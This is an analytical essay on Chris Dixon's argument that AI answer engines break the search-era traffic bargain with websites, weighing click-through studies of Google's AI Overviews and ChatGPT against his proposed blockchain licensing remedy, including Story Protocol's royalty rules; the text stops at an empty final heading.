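# Chris Dixon's argument that AI breaks the internet's economic bargain with creators

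## The unwritten bargain between websites and search engines

For about twenty-five years, websites have let search engines copy their pages for free, and search engines have sent visitors back. Chris Dixon, a venture capitalist, calls this exchange a covenant. He argues that AI systems break it because AI companies take the same content, but their products answer people's questions directly, which leaves people little reason to visit the original sites. He wants a new bargain and suggests that blockchains (shared records that many computers keep under common rules, with no single owner) could record its terms and process its payments.

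Dixon is a general partner at Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), a Silicon Valley investment firm, where he founded a16z crypto, the arm that invests in blockchain companies. It has raised nearly $10 billion across five funds, according to The Information's *Andreessen Horowitz to Drop ‘Crypto’ From Name of Flagship Blockchain Fund*. In October 2026 the firm replaced "crypto" with "frontier" in the name, though Tomlin (2026), in *A16z’s crypto predictions aged like milk*, quotes the firm as saying it will keep investing in crypto. Dixon is also a former board member of Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers that has since lost much of its traffic, and he brings it up whenever he talks about search engines and AI. Part Five of his book *Read Write Own*, published in January 2024, describes seven promising uses for blockchains. The sixth, about six pages long, is titled "Artificial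 Intelligence: A New Economic Covenant for Creators".

Dixon therefore has a financial stake in blockchains, the remedy he proposes. Molly White's review, Citation Needed's *Chris Dixon's Read Write Own*, is hostile to nearly all of the book, and she complains that he praises companies his firm has backed without disclosing the investments. That is a good reason to check his claims about blockchains against other people's evidence. It is a weaker reason to doubt his description of the old bargain, which people with no financial stake in blockchains also recognise.

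The covenant is part of a longer history Dixon tells about who controls the internet. From roughly 1990 to 2005, people mostly used what he calls protocol networks, such as email and the web. These were open technical standards with no owner, and anyone could put up a site and keep whatever it earned. Then companies built their own networks, like Facebook and YouTube, which were easier to use and free because investors subsidized them. These corporate networks have high take rates, meaning that their operators keep a large share of the money passing through them. Dixon puts the rate at or near 100 percent for almost every large social network, with YouTube the exception at 45 percent, and at up to 30 percent for payments in Apple's and Google's app stores. He presents blockchain networks as the next stage. In *The Read Write Own manifesto*, an adapted excerpt from the book, Dixon says they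 can combine the open access and low fees of the old protocols with the financial resources of a company. White calls his history revisionist, and she has a point at least about RSS, a protocol for following a site's updates. Dixon treats it as a defeated competitor, but much of podcasting still runs on it.

Search is an odd case in this scheme. The web is a protocol network, but it had no built-in way to judge the quality of sites. In The Network State Podcast's *Chris Dixon on Read Write Own* (2024), Dixon describes Google as filling that gap with a private service. The covenant is the set of terms that developed between this ownerless network of sites and the company people use to find them.

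### How the exchange works

Suppose a search engine's crawler, a program that follows links and copies the pages it reaches, finds a recipe on a cooking site. The search engine adds the page to its index, a record of which words appear on which pages and which pages link to which. When somebody searches for the dish, the results page shows the recipe's title, a line or two of its text (the snippet) and a link. Some people click the link, which gives the site referral traffic, meaning visitors who arrive through a link on another service. The site decides how to use that traffic. Benjamin Brooks of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, quoted in E-Commerce Times' *AI Search Threatens Digital Economy, Warns Researcher*, lists ads, subscriptions, donations, sales and brand exposure as the usual ways sites benefit from visitors.

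The site's income from search is therefore the number of times the search engine shows its pages, multiplied by the share of searchers who click and the average earnings per visit. A hypothetical page that appears 100,000 times, draws clicks from 5 percent of searchers and earns two cents a visit brings in $100. If the share who click falls to 1 percent, the page brings in $20, even though the search engine uses it as often as before. The site directly controls only its earnings per visit.

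Site owners who dislike the arrangement can use robots.txt, a small text file, to tell crawlers which parts of a site they may copy. Derek Slater, a former Google employee who has since consulted for Andreessen Horowitz, explains its history in a16z's *AI's Data Access Question*. Early crawlers arrived without warning and sometimes knocked small sites offline, so site owners and engineers worked out the file, along with conventions on how fast a crawler may go. Obeying robots.txt is voluntary. Slater thinks search engines went along partly because sites whose instructions they ignored would have moved behind logins and paywalls. Crawlers could copy a site unless told otherwise, and he says search could never have grown to cover billions of sites if Yahoo had needed to negotiate a separate contract with each one. Even so, site owners sued search engines, and some sites' terms of service forbade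 "deep linking", which meant linking to any page other than the front one.

Any site can formally opt out, but Dixon says in McKinsey's *Author Talks* that with Google "you can't really opt out, practically because you lose all your business." According to his book, the top 1 percent of search engines have 97 percent of search traffic, so a site that blocks the leader has almost no other source of search traffic. The search engine loses very little because, as Slater remarks, lots of other sites want to be in the index. He means this as a reason for search engines to be relaxed about refusals, but it also shows how little bargaining power any one site has. In the file's traditional form, a site can use it only to allow or refuse a crawler, not to require a certain number of visitors in return.

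### What Dixon means by a covenant

Dixon defines the bargain most fully in George and Dixon's *AI, Crypto, and Building the Next Internet with a16z’s Chris Dixon* (2025), a conversation with a colleague at a16z. He says the people who make websites let platforms, by which he means search engines and social networks, crawl their content, index it and show snippets of it "in exchange for traffic".

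Site owners and search engines never negotiated how many visitors a page should get, or for how long, so a site that loses its visitors has no contract to enforce. In Conversations with Tyler's *Chris Dixon on Blockchains, AI, and the Future of the Internet* (2025), Dixon told the economist Tyler Cowen that nobody decided on the arrangement and that it evolved. He thought it had favoured the platforms but had "worked reasonably well".

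The bargain is not a copyright licence either. A licence permits copying that the law would otherwise forbid, and by Dixon's account Google did not think it needed one and relied on fair use, the US rule that allows some copying without permission. Slater says that courts sided with the search engines in the early cases because an index extracts facts and relationships from pages and a snippet shows very little of the text. When Dixon paraphrases the deal for Cowen, he has the platform say "you let us fair use", but fair use does not require the site's permission. If the courts were right, the site's contribution was to let the crawler in when it could have blocked it.

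The covenant differs from a platform's revenue share. YouTube sells advertising around a video and pays the creator part of the proceeds. Under the covenant, a search engine pays the site nothing and keeps everything it earns from ads on its own results page, but it sends the site visitors, who may or may not bring in money. The search engine's take rate on any money they do bring in is zero, unless the site sells its advertising through Google, as many do. That may be why Dixon, who is generally critical of platforms, looks back on this arrangement with some fondness.

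### One-boxing

Google sometimes showed a website's answer directly on its results page, a practice called one-boxing, so searchers had no need to click through to the site. Dixon told George that Google had done this with Stack Overflow, Wikipedia, lyrics sites, Yelp and travel sites. He considers these cases occasional breaches of a covenant that otherwise held.

Dixon does not say precisely when one-boxing breaches the bargain. On the Network State Podcast he said that one-boxing is when Google shows a site's content "without linking back". A year later, with George, he objected that answers appeared in the results "instead of driving traffic to the site". A box with a link underneath would be a breach only under the later description. That must be the one he means, since he also says that people with an answer in front of them have no reason to click. But then ordinary snippets can be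 breaches too, because someone who wants to know what year a bridge opened can often read it in the snippet. Dixon also told McKinsey that sites expected only "some amount" of traffic, and a site whose daily visits from Google fell from a thousand to fifty would still be getting that.

The definition can be repaired by saying that a search engine may show enough of a page for the searcher to judge whether to visit, but not so much that the visit becomes pointless. One-boxing then counts as a breach, and the examples show that the covenant has little to do with owning content. Wikipedia's text is under a free licence that lets anyone reuse it, so Google could comply with the licence and still break the covenant. This would still harm Wikipedia, which needs visitors to find new contributors and has servers to pay for. A lyrics site usually does not own the songs it prints, and Stack Overflow's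 answers come from its users. Each of these sites stood to lose visitors, and Dixon recalls being one-boxed as among the biggest fears of anyone who runs a content site, because traffic can drop overnight.

Yelp, a site for reviews of local businesses, is a less fitting example. Dixon complains that Google promoted its own content over its rivals'. That complaint is about Google using its control of the results page to favour a competing product, not about Google taking content from Yelp. This is a problem for competition law, and it could have hurt Yelp even if Google had never copied its reviews.

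### A promise or a habit

This does not settle whether Google owed anyone those visitors. Google could change how it sent them whenever it liked, so the practice may have been only a habit rather than an obligation.

Whether the bargain was a promise or only a habit matters for just one of Dixon's two complaints. He worries that if visitors stop coming, people will have less reason to put anything on the open web. That worry applies even if search engines never promised to send traffic, because sites came to depend on it anyway. He also told George that AI companies trained their systems on material people had published under the old covenant, in which traffic was "the premise and the promise". This second complaint accuses somebody of breaking faith, so it holds only if the bargain was more than a habit.

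The case that search engines made websites a promise is stronger than it first looks. People often take on obligations through their conduct. If a company lets others build their livelihoods around a practice for years, and makes a great deal of money from what they build, most of us would say it owes them something before it stops, even if only a warning. Google also behaved like a party to a deal. It respected robots.txt when this was only a norm, and it let rights holders remove their books from Google Book Search, its library-scanning project, though Slater says no law required it to. O'Reilly's *Rising Tide Rents and Robber Baron Rents* describes Google's founding promise as finding the right page and "then sending you on your way". Strictly, that is a promise to searchers, but keeping it also sends visitors to websites. The founder of the gadget blog Gizmodo, writing in Alta, calls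 the arrangement a social contract.

However, Google introduced one-boxing without asking the sites, and most of them stayed because they had to. Dixon says social networks now cut the reach of posts that contain links, to keep users inside the app, which by his definition should also count as a breach. An arrangement that one party can rewrite at will hardly seems like a promise. If Slater is right that search engines honoured robots.txt to keep sites from closing off access, self-interest explains their good behaviour about as well as a promise does. Dixon's own firm, a16z, argues in an essay on the "freedom to learn" that publishers choose whether to post openly, and that once they do, readers are free to learn from the material and build new technology with what they learn. That view leaves little room for the idea that sites are owed visitors in return. Dixon need not agree with every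 policy paper his firm publishes, but these two positions are awkward to hold together.

Sending visitors to websites seems to have been more a habit of search engines than a commitment. Search engines did in practice commit to staying out of pages that sites had closed to them, but there is no sign that they ever committed to a number of visits or to a limit on how much of an answer they would show. The remaining moral claim rests on sites' reliance on search traffic, which varied. The claim is strong for a recipe site built around search results and weaker for the blogs of 2002 to 2008, when, as Gizmodo's founder recalls, search traffic only supplemented readers who mostly came by choice.

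Even if the bargain was a promise, only some AI companies could have broken it. Google took part in the old exchange and now makes AI systems, so Dixon can at least accuse it of breaking a covenant. OpenAI and Anthropic made no such promise, and they did not yet exist when many of the pages in question went online. Against them, Dixon has to rely on his worry about the future, which depends on whether visitors have in fact stopped coming to websites.

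## How AI answers break the bargain, and what the traffic figures show

Dixon has made his case against AI several times since the book appeared, most fully in the George and Dixon conversation of February 2025. Put in order, it runs like this:

1. People published websites in the expectation that search engines and social networks would send them visitors.
2. AI companies trained their models on what those people had published.
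3. AI systems answer questions directly, so users have little reason to click through to the sites.
4. Sites without visitors lose their income, and new sites lose the main way people used to discover them.
5. The long tail, meaning the very many small websites outside the few largest services, withers. Three to five AI services remain, and the internet comes to resemble American broadcast television in the 1970s, with its four channels.

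The claims about past publishing and training explain why creators might feel cheated, but the forecast does not depend on them. An AI system that had never trained on a cooking site could still read a recipe there when somebody asked for one, and the site would still lose the visit. In the forecast, income falls only if clicks fall, and small sites disappear only if their owners needed the income or the audience. Dixon also has to assume that lost clicks make up a large part of a site's traffic, and that the site has no other way to get paid or be found.

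Dixon says direct answers are "probably better for users", and he told Cowen that he probably uses Claude and ChatGPT more than Google. He worries about what happens when everybody does the same. Each person saves a little time by not visiting the website, and nobody clicks through just to keep the site running.

### Training use and answering use

When Dixon told McKinsey that AI companies will "use your content to make those systems smarter" without sending traffic back, he conflated two uses of a website: training, in which the content is used to build a model, and answering, in which an AI system reads the content when someone asks a question, to compose its reply.

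Blocking an AI company's crawler does not undo training that has already happened, and it is hard to tell how much a given page contributed to a model. *A Participatory Content-Aware Web* (2025) summarises a talk in which the technical publisher Tim O'Reilly compares training to grinding steak into hamburger, which cannot be turned back into steak. When a system instead fetches particular pages to answer a question, it can name them, and a site can refuse later requests. O'Reilly concludes that AI companies need continuing access to creators' work and therefore don't hold all the power. That seems right for news and prices, but less convincing for information a model can already supply from its training, such as how to boil an egg.

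Either use can draw visitors away from a site. A programming site can lose readers to a model that learned from its old answers, and a news site can lose them to a summary of a story it published that morning. Dixon's complaint that AI companies exploited material published under the old covenant is about training. Most of the good measurements, though, are of the effects of answering, particularly by AI Overviews, the summaries that Google has placed on many results pages since May 2024.

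### Do people stop clicking?

For a long time publishers had little evidence for their complaints, but the evidence is much better now. In September 2025 Amit Mehta, the judge in the US search monopoly case against Google, refused to make the company let publishers withhold their work from its AI products. He had heard no testimony from publishers, and wrote that "there can be no cure without evidence to support it" (Radsch, 2026, *No Cure Without Evidence?*).

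Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, tracked the browsing of 900 US adults during March 2025. About 18 percent of their searches produced an AI Overview. On pages with an Overview, people clicked an ordinary result in 8 percent of visits and a source cited in the Overview in 1 percent. On pages without one, they clicked an ordinary result in 15 percent of visits. But Overviews appear more often for long queries and for questions, which might draw fewer clicks anyway. The gap remained after the researchers controlled for query length and wording, though they say their data cannot establish that Overviews caused it.

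Agarwal and Sen (2026), in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, ran an experiment to test whether AI Overviews reduce clicks to outside websites. In January 2026 they recruited 1,065 American Chrome users and had them install a browser extension for two weeks. For 374 people, the extension removed AI Overviews and moved the other results up to fill the space. Another 396 saw Google as usual. On searches that triggered an Overview, seeing it cut clicks to outside websites by about 38 percent, from 0.61 per search to 0.38. On searches that triggered no Overview, the groups clicked at nearly the same rate, as they should if the Overview was the cause. Over 95 percent of both groups noticed no change to the page or were unsure. The participants were fairly active desktop users, so the result may not carry over exactly to phones.

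The 38 percent figure applies only to searches with an Overview, about 42 percent of the total. Across all searches, the figures imply a loss of roughly 15 percent of clicks. Google could greatly increase that loss by showing Overviews more often.

*Examining New Research, "AI in Search Reduces Publisher Referrals"* (Lazuk, 2026) describes a second experiment that Stephanie Wang and colleagues ran with 1,100 people. Removing Google's AI features raised the click-through rate by 8.8 percentage points. Giving people only AI Mode, Google's conversational version of search, lowered it by 18.8 points.

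Both experiments are also relevant to Dixon's concession about the benefit to users. Agarwal and Sen's participants found searching just as easy, and the results just as good, without Overviews. Wang's participants trusted and liked Google less when they had only AI Mode. People who choose a chatbot may well be getting something better, but Dixon seems to have conceded more than he needed to about Google's summaries.

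*Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic* (Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan, 2026) measures the loss at a site that depends on visitors. It compares about half a million English Wikipedia articles with their German versions from December 2023 to December 2024. Google's Overviews became standard in the United States in May 2024, but not in Germany during that period. After May, average search visits fell by about 16 percent for the English articles and about 11 percent for the German ones. The paper attributes only the difference to Overviews, a loss of 5.45 percent (4.82 percent in a parallel comparison with French). Looking at English Wikipedia alone would have made the effect seem about three times as large. Most of the alarming figures that publishers quote are before-and-after comparisons with the same flaw.

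Five percent is about 100 million visits a month. It probably understates the effect of seeing an Overview, because only about 40 percent of English Wikipedia's traffic comes from the United States, and many searches there produced no Overview. Southern (2026) reports in *What Wikipedia Reveals About AI Overviews And Web Traffic* that Google disputes the Wikipedia study's referral measure.

Chatbots send fewer people to other websites than Google does. In *AI Search as an Information Intermediary*, Shi, Gu and Zhu (2026) used records of US desktop browsing from October 2024 to July 2025. They found that 5.4 percent of ChatGPT sessions and 31.1 percent of Google queries were followed by a visit to an outside website. The two figures are not fully comparable, because some ChatGPT tasks, such as polishing an email, would never have led to a website visit. Roughly five to seven months after adopting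 ChatGPT, households also made about 39 percent fewer ordinary searches than households that had not yet adopted it. But households chose when to start, so ChatGPT may not have caused all of the difference. Households had no control over when OpenAI opened ChatGPT's search feature to people without accounts. After that change, Shi and colleagues could detect no overall change in ordinary searching, only a drop among people who searched less to begin with.

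Columbia Journalism Review reports that TollBit, a marketplace where publishers deal with AI companies, estimated in February 2025 that AI search bots drive 95.7 percent less click-through traffic than Google search. TollBit has a commercial interest in the issue, but its estimate is consistent with other evidence of lost traffic. Others, including Matthew Prince, the head of the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare, compare the number of pages a company's crawler copies with the number of visitors the company sends back. This comparison helps show who bears the cost of crawling, but it is a poor measure of lost visits, because a crawler collecting training data copies many pages that no user has asked about.

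### Google's reply

Google's head of search, Reid (2025), wrote in *AI in Search is driving more queries and higher quality clicks* that total clicks from Google to websites had been "relatively stable" over the previous year. She added that people were searching more and that Google was sending slightly more "quality clicks", meaning visits where the user doesn't quickly go back to Google, but she gave no numbers for any of these claims.

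In a later article with slightly revised estimates (39.8 percent fewer clicks), Agarwal and Sen found no difference between their groups in how long people stayed on the sites they clicked or how quickly they left. People with Overviews also didn't search more often. Only about 8 percent of all clicks were on links inside the Overviews. Two weeks may be too short to detect a slow change in habits, so Reid could still be right that people search more than they did a few years ago. But testing her claim about better clicks would require data that Google has not published, though it has them.

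Stable total traffic wouldn't help Dixon's small sites much. Reid acknowledges that some sites are losing traffic while forums, videos and podcasts gain it. Critics quoted by Press Gazette say any growth is going to Reddit and to Google's own YouTube.

Evidence from a single website favours Google, because it suggests that some sites get real traffic from links in AI answers. *Google's AI Features Sent One Site An Estimated 21% Of Its Clicks* (Southern, 2026) reports that a website that opted out of Google's AI features estimated that they had been supplying 21 percent of its clicks from Google. Its net loss may have been smaller, since its ordinary listings may have gained clicks after it opted out. By contrast, DMG Media, which owns the Daily Mail, told the UK competition regulator that click-through rates had fallen by as much as 89 percent, according to *Publishers report traffic losses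 as Google expands AI search* (Abu-Fadel, 2026). That figure is the worst case, and it comes from a company that wants the regulator to act.

### What a small site loses

Suppose a recipe site gets 10,000 visits a month from Google, earns two cents on each and costs $150 a month to run. It takes in $200, and its owner keeps $50. If AI Overviews then appear on 42 percent of the searches that bring people in, and cut the clicks from those searches by 38 percent, the site gets about 8,400 visits and takes in $168. Its owner keeps $18.

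The average probably understates the loss for a site like this, because Overviews appear more often for questions, and the site exists to answer them. If every search that leads to the site produced an Overview, it would have 6,200 visits and $124 a month, and the owner would be paying $26 of the running costs. If it lost 5 percent of its traffic, as Wikipedia did, the owner would still have $40 left. So the measured effects range from an annoyance to a reason to close the site, depending mostly on how often Google itself answers the questions the site covers.

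The effect on a site also depends on where else its readers come from. AllMind's *Google Search referrals to the web have plummeted* reports figures from the analytics company Chartbeat showing that Google search referrals to publishers fell 34 percent in a year, while their total traffic fell only 6 percent. A Digital Content Next survey of premium publishers, cited in *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026), found that Google referrals fell by a median of 10 percent over eight weeks in mid-2025. Most of these publishers had other readers, which the recipe site may not have.

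### Stack Overflow

Dixon's main example is Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers whose board he once sat on. On Conversations with Tyler in March 2025, he said its traffic was down "I don't know — 80 percent" and called it "the canary in the coal mine". He gave no source or starting date, so the figure is best treated as a guess.

Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan cite two studies, by Burtch and colleagues and by del Rio-Chanona and colleagues, which found that people took part less and asked fewer questions on Stack Overflow after ChatGPT appeared. Those studies measured contributions rather than visits, so they support Dixon's claim that traffic fell but don't confirm by how much. AI is unlikely to be the only cause. After more than a decade of collecting answers to common programming questions, Stack Overflow would get fewer new questions anyway, particularly if it turns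 away duplicates. Dixon also says Google was already "one-boxing" the site's answers, or showing them directly in search results. Still, coding assistants such as Copilot and Cursor now answer programmers' questions inside the software where they write code, and this is probably the largest cause of the recent fall.

It is unclear how far Stack Overflow's experience applies to other sites. Programmers took up AI early, and they can check an answer by running the code. Most of the damage probably came from AI models trained on the site's content, so Stack Overflow could not have kept its readers by blocking crawlers later. Reddit also relies on people answering each other, but Zhang and colleagues found that comments and the number of people commenting rose in Reddit communities after exposure to Google's AI Overviews. Those summaries cite Reddit often, and Reddit has a data agreement with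 Google.

### Is the long tail withering?

Small sites do seem to suffer more. Chartbeat reported that search referrals fell 60 percent for small publishers, 47 percent for medium ones and 22 percent for large ones. Padilla and colleagues, also cited in Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan's survey of the research, found that people browsed smaller websites less after they started using AI chatbots. However, ChatGPT sends few visitors, and Shi and colleagues found that its referrals, added up across households, are spread over more sites than Google's. Sites that depend on advertising get a smaller share of ChatGPT's referrals than of Google's, while reference works and software tools get a larger share.

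It is much less clear whether people are publishing less. Programmers ask fewer questions on Stack Overflow, but Redditors write more comments. On Wikipedia, Lyu and colleagues found that views fell most for articles resembling what ChatGPT writes, but their evidence that editing fell was weaker. Some newsrooms have shrunk. Business Insider cut 21 percent of its staff after its search traffic fell 55 percent between April 2022 and April 2025, according to UCLA Anderson Review's *Large Language Models Are Pushing the Web Toward Zero Clicks*, but that period begins before ChatGPT existed and two years before AI Overviews. *Strategic Response of News Publishers to Generative AI* (2025) reports that news sites were mainly losing direct visitors until May 2024, while visits from search held steady, and that both fell afterwards. Something other than AI answers was therefore already drawing readers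 away. None of these studies measures how much people publish on the web as a whole.

The comparison with 1970s television only partly fits. A viewer in 1975 who wanted a programme about repairing clocks couldn't find one, whereas an AI system will explain how to do it. The old networks also paid for their programmes. Dixon's point about newcomers is stronger. He asks how a new site can find an audience when nobody follows links, and he credits his own early blog with starting much of his career. By his account, internet traffic is already concentrated, with fewer than ten services carrying 90 percent of it. He also told George that consumer AI products have weak network effects and that users can switch between them fairly easily, so the three to five survivors might have to compete.

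When Cowen asked what a magazine should do, Dixon forecast a "death of the middle". He expects cheap, AI-made mass content and distinctive human work to survive while ordinary mid-sized media shrink, much as department stores such as Sears lost out to Amazon and luxury brands. He called this a naive default assumption, and Chartbeat's figures don't fit it neatly, because small publishers lost more search traffic than medium ones. But not every small publisher is a boutique offering distinctive work. A newsletter whose readers pay for its author's voice can survive without Google, unlike a site that explains how to remove wine stains. If Dixon is right about boutiques, the long tail will lose many sites but not disappear. New boutiques will still need to find their first readers.

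### Paywalls and commissioned data

Dixon foresees two bad outcomes without a new bargain. In one, sites put up paywalls and block crawlers, and the open web breaks into silos. In his December 2024 a16z crypto op-ed, *Blockchain innovation will put an AI-powered internet back into users' hands*, he writes that formerly open sites have already added paywalls, removed archives and restricted the interfaces that other programs use to read their data. Newspapers were charging readers long before AI, so not all of this is a response to it. Paywalls help only sites that people will pay for. Agarwal and Sen point out that AI answers may get worse if good publishers withhold their work. That risk gives AI companies some reason to bargain.

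In the other outcome, AI companies stop relying on the web and pay people, often offshore, to produce training material to order. Dixon writes in his book that this already happens in "content farms", buildings full of workers writing for AI systems. White checked his two sources for her Citation Needed review and found that neither supports the claim. One, a New York Times article, mentions only in passing that OpenAI trains on content from "human A.I. trainers". The other, from MIT Technology Review, is about junk websites that AI writes to attract advertising.

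White is right about the citations, but paid writing for AI did exist. Werdmuller (2023), in *AI data training companies like Scale AI are hiring poets*, linked to a report on the practice four months before the book came out and remarked that the poets were helping to eliminate the possibility of being paid for their own work. Hiring poets still falls well short of employing buildings full of workers. 404 Media reported in 2026 that AI companies were also buying printed books to scan for training, a source Dixon didn't mention.

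AI companies can train models on commissioned poems and scanned books instead of the web. But to tell a user what the city council decided last night, a company has to read somebody's reporting or hire its own reporters.

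## Dixon's remedy: creators and AI companies agree terms on a blockchain

Dixon wants AI companies to pay for the content they use. In the plan he described to McKinsey, creators would pool their content and bargain with AI companies as a group over the price and how companies may use it. A company that accepted the terms could join the network and use the content. In his a16z crypto op-ed, Dixon proposes using smart contracts to enforce the terms. These are programs on a blockchain that hold money and pay it out by fixed rules.

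The pool is the important part of the proposal because one cooking site has as little power over an AI company as over a search engine. If most cooking sites refused together, the company would have to negotiate. Dixon says the two sides would "collectively decide" what works best for everybody, but collective bargaining is usually less friendly than that.

A pool of creators doesn't strictly need a blockchain, since workers formed unions with paper membership cards, but it may need a change in the law. According to RadicalxChange's *Two radical ways to share AI ownership*, the people who might demand better terms for their data "aren't legally allowed to organize for them". Competition law tends to treat independent businesses that agree on a price as a cartel, and writing the price into a smart contract wouldn't change that.

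### Promises in code

A company could run the pool, but Dixon expects any company in the middle to eventually slant the rules in its own favour, as he thinks Google has. His version of Google's old motto, "don't be evil", is "can't be evil". He told McKinsey that a promise to charge no fees can be written into a blockchain's code "in a way that can never change".

The promise is supposed to hold because no single operator runs the program. Many computers keep the same record and run the same code, so if one operator edits a copy to award himself a fee, the others reject the result. a16z's *Computers that make commitments* (2020) describes this as "putting the code in charge" and claims that the software would keep its commitments even if everyone who built it disappeared.

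Molly White objects in her Citation Needed review that blockchains regularly change their code. She points out that Dixon admits this when he writes about communities agreeing on software changes, and she doubts that those communities always look after every member or resist capture. Dixon makes a similar admission in his op-ed when he writes that nobody can alter the rules "without consensus", which is a weaker promise than "never".

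The best reply is that a public change that needs wide agreement is harder to abuse than a decision made inside one company. Google began one-boxing without asking anyone. On a well-run blockchain, websites would at least see such a change coming, and those with a vote could oppose it. This seems a real advantage, but its size depends on who holds the votes. If large investors or AI companies hold most of them, a small site would again have to trust somebody else.

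The promise of no fees also needs qualifying, because somebody has to pay for the computers that run a blockchain. Dixon told Cowen on Conversations with Tyler that a transfer on some newer blockchains takes about a second and costs about a penny. The political scientist Dave Karpf, who reviewed *Read Write Own* in 2024, doubts that blockchains are the reason fees are low. He argues that OpenSea, a marketplace for digital collectibles, takes only 2.5 percent because traders would leave if it took 15 or 30. If he is right, creators would get low fees from any marketplace they could easily leave.

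### Story Protocol

Dixon's main example is Story Protocol, a blockchain for intellectual property in which Andreessen Horowitz has invested. A creator registers a picture, video or piece of music, and the system issues an NFT, a unique token that represents the work. The creator then chooses licence terms. Unity Nodes explain that the licence is an ordinary legal contract that exists off the blockchain, and that Story copies its terms into the blockchain record. If someone breaks those terms, the creator should therefore have a contract to take to court.

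Anyone who accepts the terms can use the work without asking. In his conversation with George, Dixon contrasts this with the usual way of getting permission, contacting a company and negotiating. He says that OpenAI paid the picture library Shutterstock $100 million, but that only large companies can make deals like that. On Story, an illustrator with forty drawings could also offer a licence.

On Story, however, each creator sets terms alone, unlike in the pool that Dixon described to McKinsey. This saves everyone a lot of negotiation, but it gives the illustrator no more bargaining power than before. If she asks for 10 percent and a rival with similar drawings asks for 2, the buyer will go to the rival. Dixon's case needs deals to be both easier to reach and better for creators, as the pool is meant to make them, but Story only makes them easier to reach.

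Registration doesn't prove authorship either. A stranger could register a blogger's old posts before the blogger has heard of Story, and the blockchain would preserve the false claim. Story's defence is that the claim is public and the real author can contest it through a dispute module in Story's software. Copyright offices also don't generally investigate who wrote a book. But the blogger has to find the false entry first, and somebody has to judge the evidence, which the code can't do.

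### A film that earns $1,000

Suppose an artist registers a character and asks for 10 percent of whatever others earn from it. A second artist remixes the character and asks for 10 percent as well. A studio then makes a film from the remix, and the film earns $1,000. The first artist's share depends on which of two royalty rules the works use.

Under the rule that Story calls Liquid Absolute Percentage, a work's creator is owed a share of the revenue from everything made from it, however many steps later. The character's creator and the remixer each receive $100 from the film. Under Liquid Relative Percentage, creators pay only the creator of the work they directly built on. The remixer receives $100 from the film and passes on 10 percent of that, or $10, to the character's creator.

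| | Absolute rule | Relative rule |
|---|---|---|
| Film | $800 | $900 |
| Remix | $100 | $90 |
| Character | $100 | $10 |

These figures follow Story's own examples, in which the first work's royalty is 5 percent and the second's is 10 percent. In Story's *Royalty Module*, a third work that earns 100 tokens keeps 85, because both royalties are deducted from its revenue. In Story's *Liquid Relative Percentage (LRP)*, the third work keeps 90, the second gets 9.5 and the first gets 0.5.

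Both rules work poorly for long chains of remixes. Under the absolute rule, if ten earlier works are each owed 10 percent, they take everything an eleventh earns. Under the relative rule, the first artist's share shrinks tenfold with each further step. Chainflow's *Royalty & Revenue in Story Protocol* says that Story limits how many parents and ancestors a work can have. In 2024 only the absolute rule existed, though Story Protocol's *Royalty (Module)* said the network's governance could approve others. Adding a rule is a fairly harmless example of the changes White has in mind, because it doesn't break existing licences.

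Dixon told George that the system works "as long as the money flows back". But cinemas and streaming services pay for the film in ordinary money, and the smart contract has no access to their accounts. It divides only what somebody sends it, in a token that Story has approved. If the film earns $1,000 and the studio declares only $400, the artists get the right shares of $400. To find the other $600, they would need an auditor and perhaps a lawyer, as they would with a paper contract.

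Story also divides the rights to each work's income into 100 royalty tokens, which the owner can sell. An artist can use them to raise cash before the film comes out, but speculators can also trade them. Dixon usually answers worries about speculation by saying that blockchains attract two distinct cultures, one building networks and the other mainly after money (*Top crypto investor Chris Dixon on ‘the computer versus the casino’*, 2024). Karpf replies that the two were never separate, citing Axie Infinity, a game that promised players an income before its economy collapsed.

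### A model trained on a billion pages

Before a smart contract can pay royalties on a language model's answer, someone must specify which pages contributed to it and by how much. This attribution problem doesn't arise when a studio borrows a character, because the studio knows whose character it is. But a model that explains how to poach an egg may have learned from thousands of pages on the subject, and nobody can identify a single one as the source.

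In principle, a page's contribution to an answer could be measured by training the model again without that page and checking whether the answer gets worse. Repeating this for every page would be prohibitively expensive. More fundamentally, the test fails when pages overlap. If a thousand pages give the same advice about eggs, removing any one of them changes nothing, so each would score zero even though the model learned the advice from them collectively. Researchers can get around this by averaging a page's effect over many different combinations of pages, but that requires even more training runs.

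In practice, methods for tracing a model's output to its training data give only approximate answers. Influence functions use the finished model to estimate how its output would change if a given training example had counted for slightly more or less. Other tools search the training data for passages that match the output, which finds copied sentences but misses borrowed ideas. These methods are useful for studying models, but they seem a shaky basis for paying people, because the estimates are rough and everyone who received a small share would have a reason to dispute them.

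Paying creators is easier when an AI system uses their pages to answer questions, because its operator can log each page it fetches and pay a fee for it. The operator still can't tell exactly how much the page contributed to the answer, but creators and AI companies could agree on a fee per visit instead.

Makridis and Ammons (2025), in *Governing the large language model commons*, make the scholarly case for licensing on a blockchain. They see the problem largely as one of transaction costs, because an AI developer can say that finding and negotiating with every owner would cost too much. If every piece of content came with an NFT, the developer could look up the owner and buy the right to train on it. That would settle whom to pay but not how much, since, as they also note, developers often don't know beforehand which data will be valuable.

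A pool could avoid attribution by charging for the whole collection and giving every page an equal share. Suppose it collects $100 million a year, the sum Dixon says OpenAI paid Shutterstock, and the model was trained on a billion pages. Each page then earns ten cents a year. The recipe site whose revenue fell from $200 to $168 a month loses $384 a year, and if it has 300 pages, it gets $30 from the pool. Covering the whole loss would take a pool of about $1.3 billion a year, which several AI companies could perhaps fund together.

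If the pool paid ten cents for each page separately, even a one-cent transfer fee would matter, but it could easily pay each site once a year instead. A more serious problem is that equal shares reward site owners for having more pages. An owner could split every recipe into five pages, or have an AI system write a million new recipes. The pool would then have to decide which pages are worth paying for, and its members would soon be arguing about attribution again.

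### Why would an AI company join?

An AI company can copy an open website without using the blockchain where the site's owner registered it. Makridis and Ammons call enforcement one of the major gaps in using NFTs this way. RadicalxChange says that no single company can afford to pay for data while its competitors train on the same material for free.

Defenders of the idea can fairly answer that a land registry doesn't stop trespassers either, but it shows honest buyers whom to pay and helps owners in court. A blockchain registry could do the same for content, provided courts require AI companies to have a licence or sites manage to keep AI crawlers out. In either case, the pressure to pay comes from outside the blockchain. Dixon's firm, a16z, isn't adding to that pressure, since it has argued against letting publishers put large parts of the internet off limits to AI by private agreement.

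An AI company has a much better reason to pay for material it can't get by crawling. Story itself seems to have reached this conclusion.

### What became of Story

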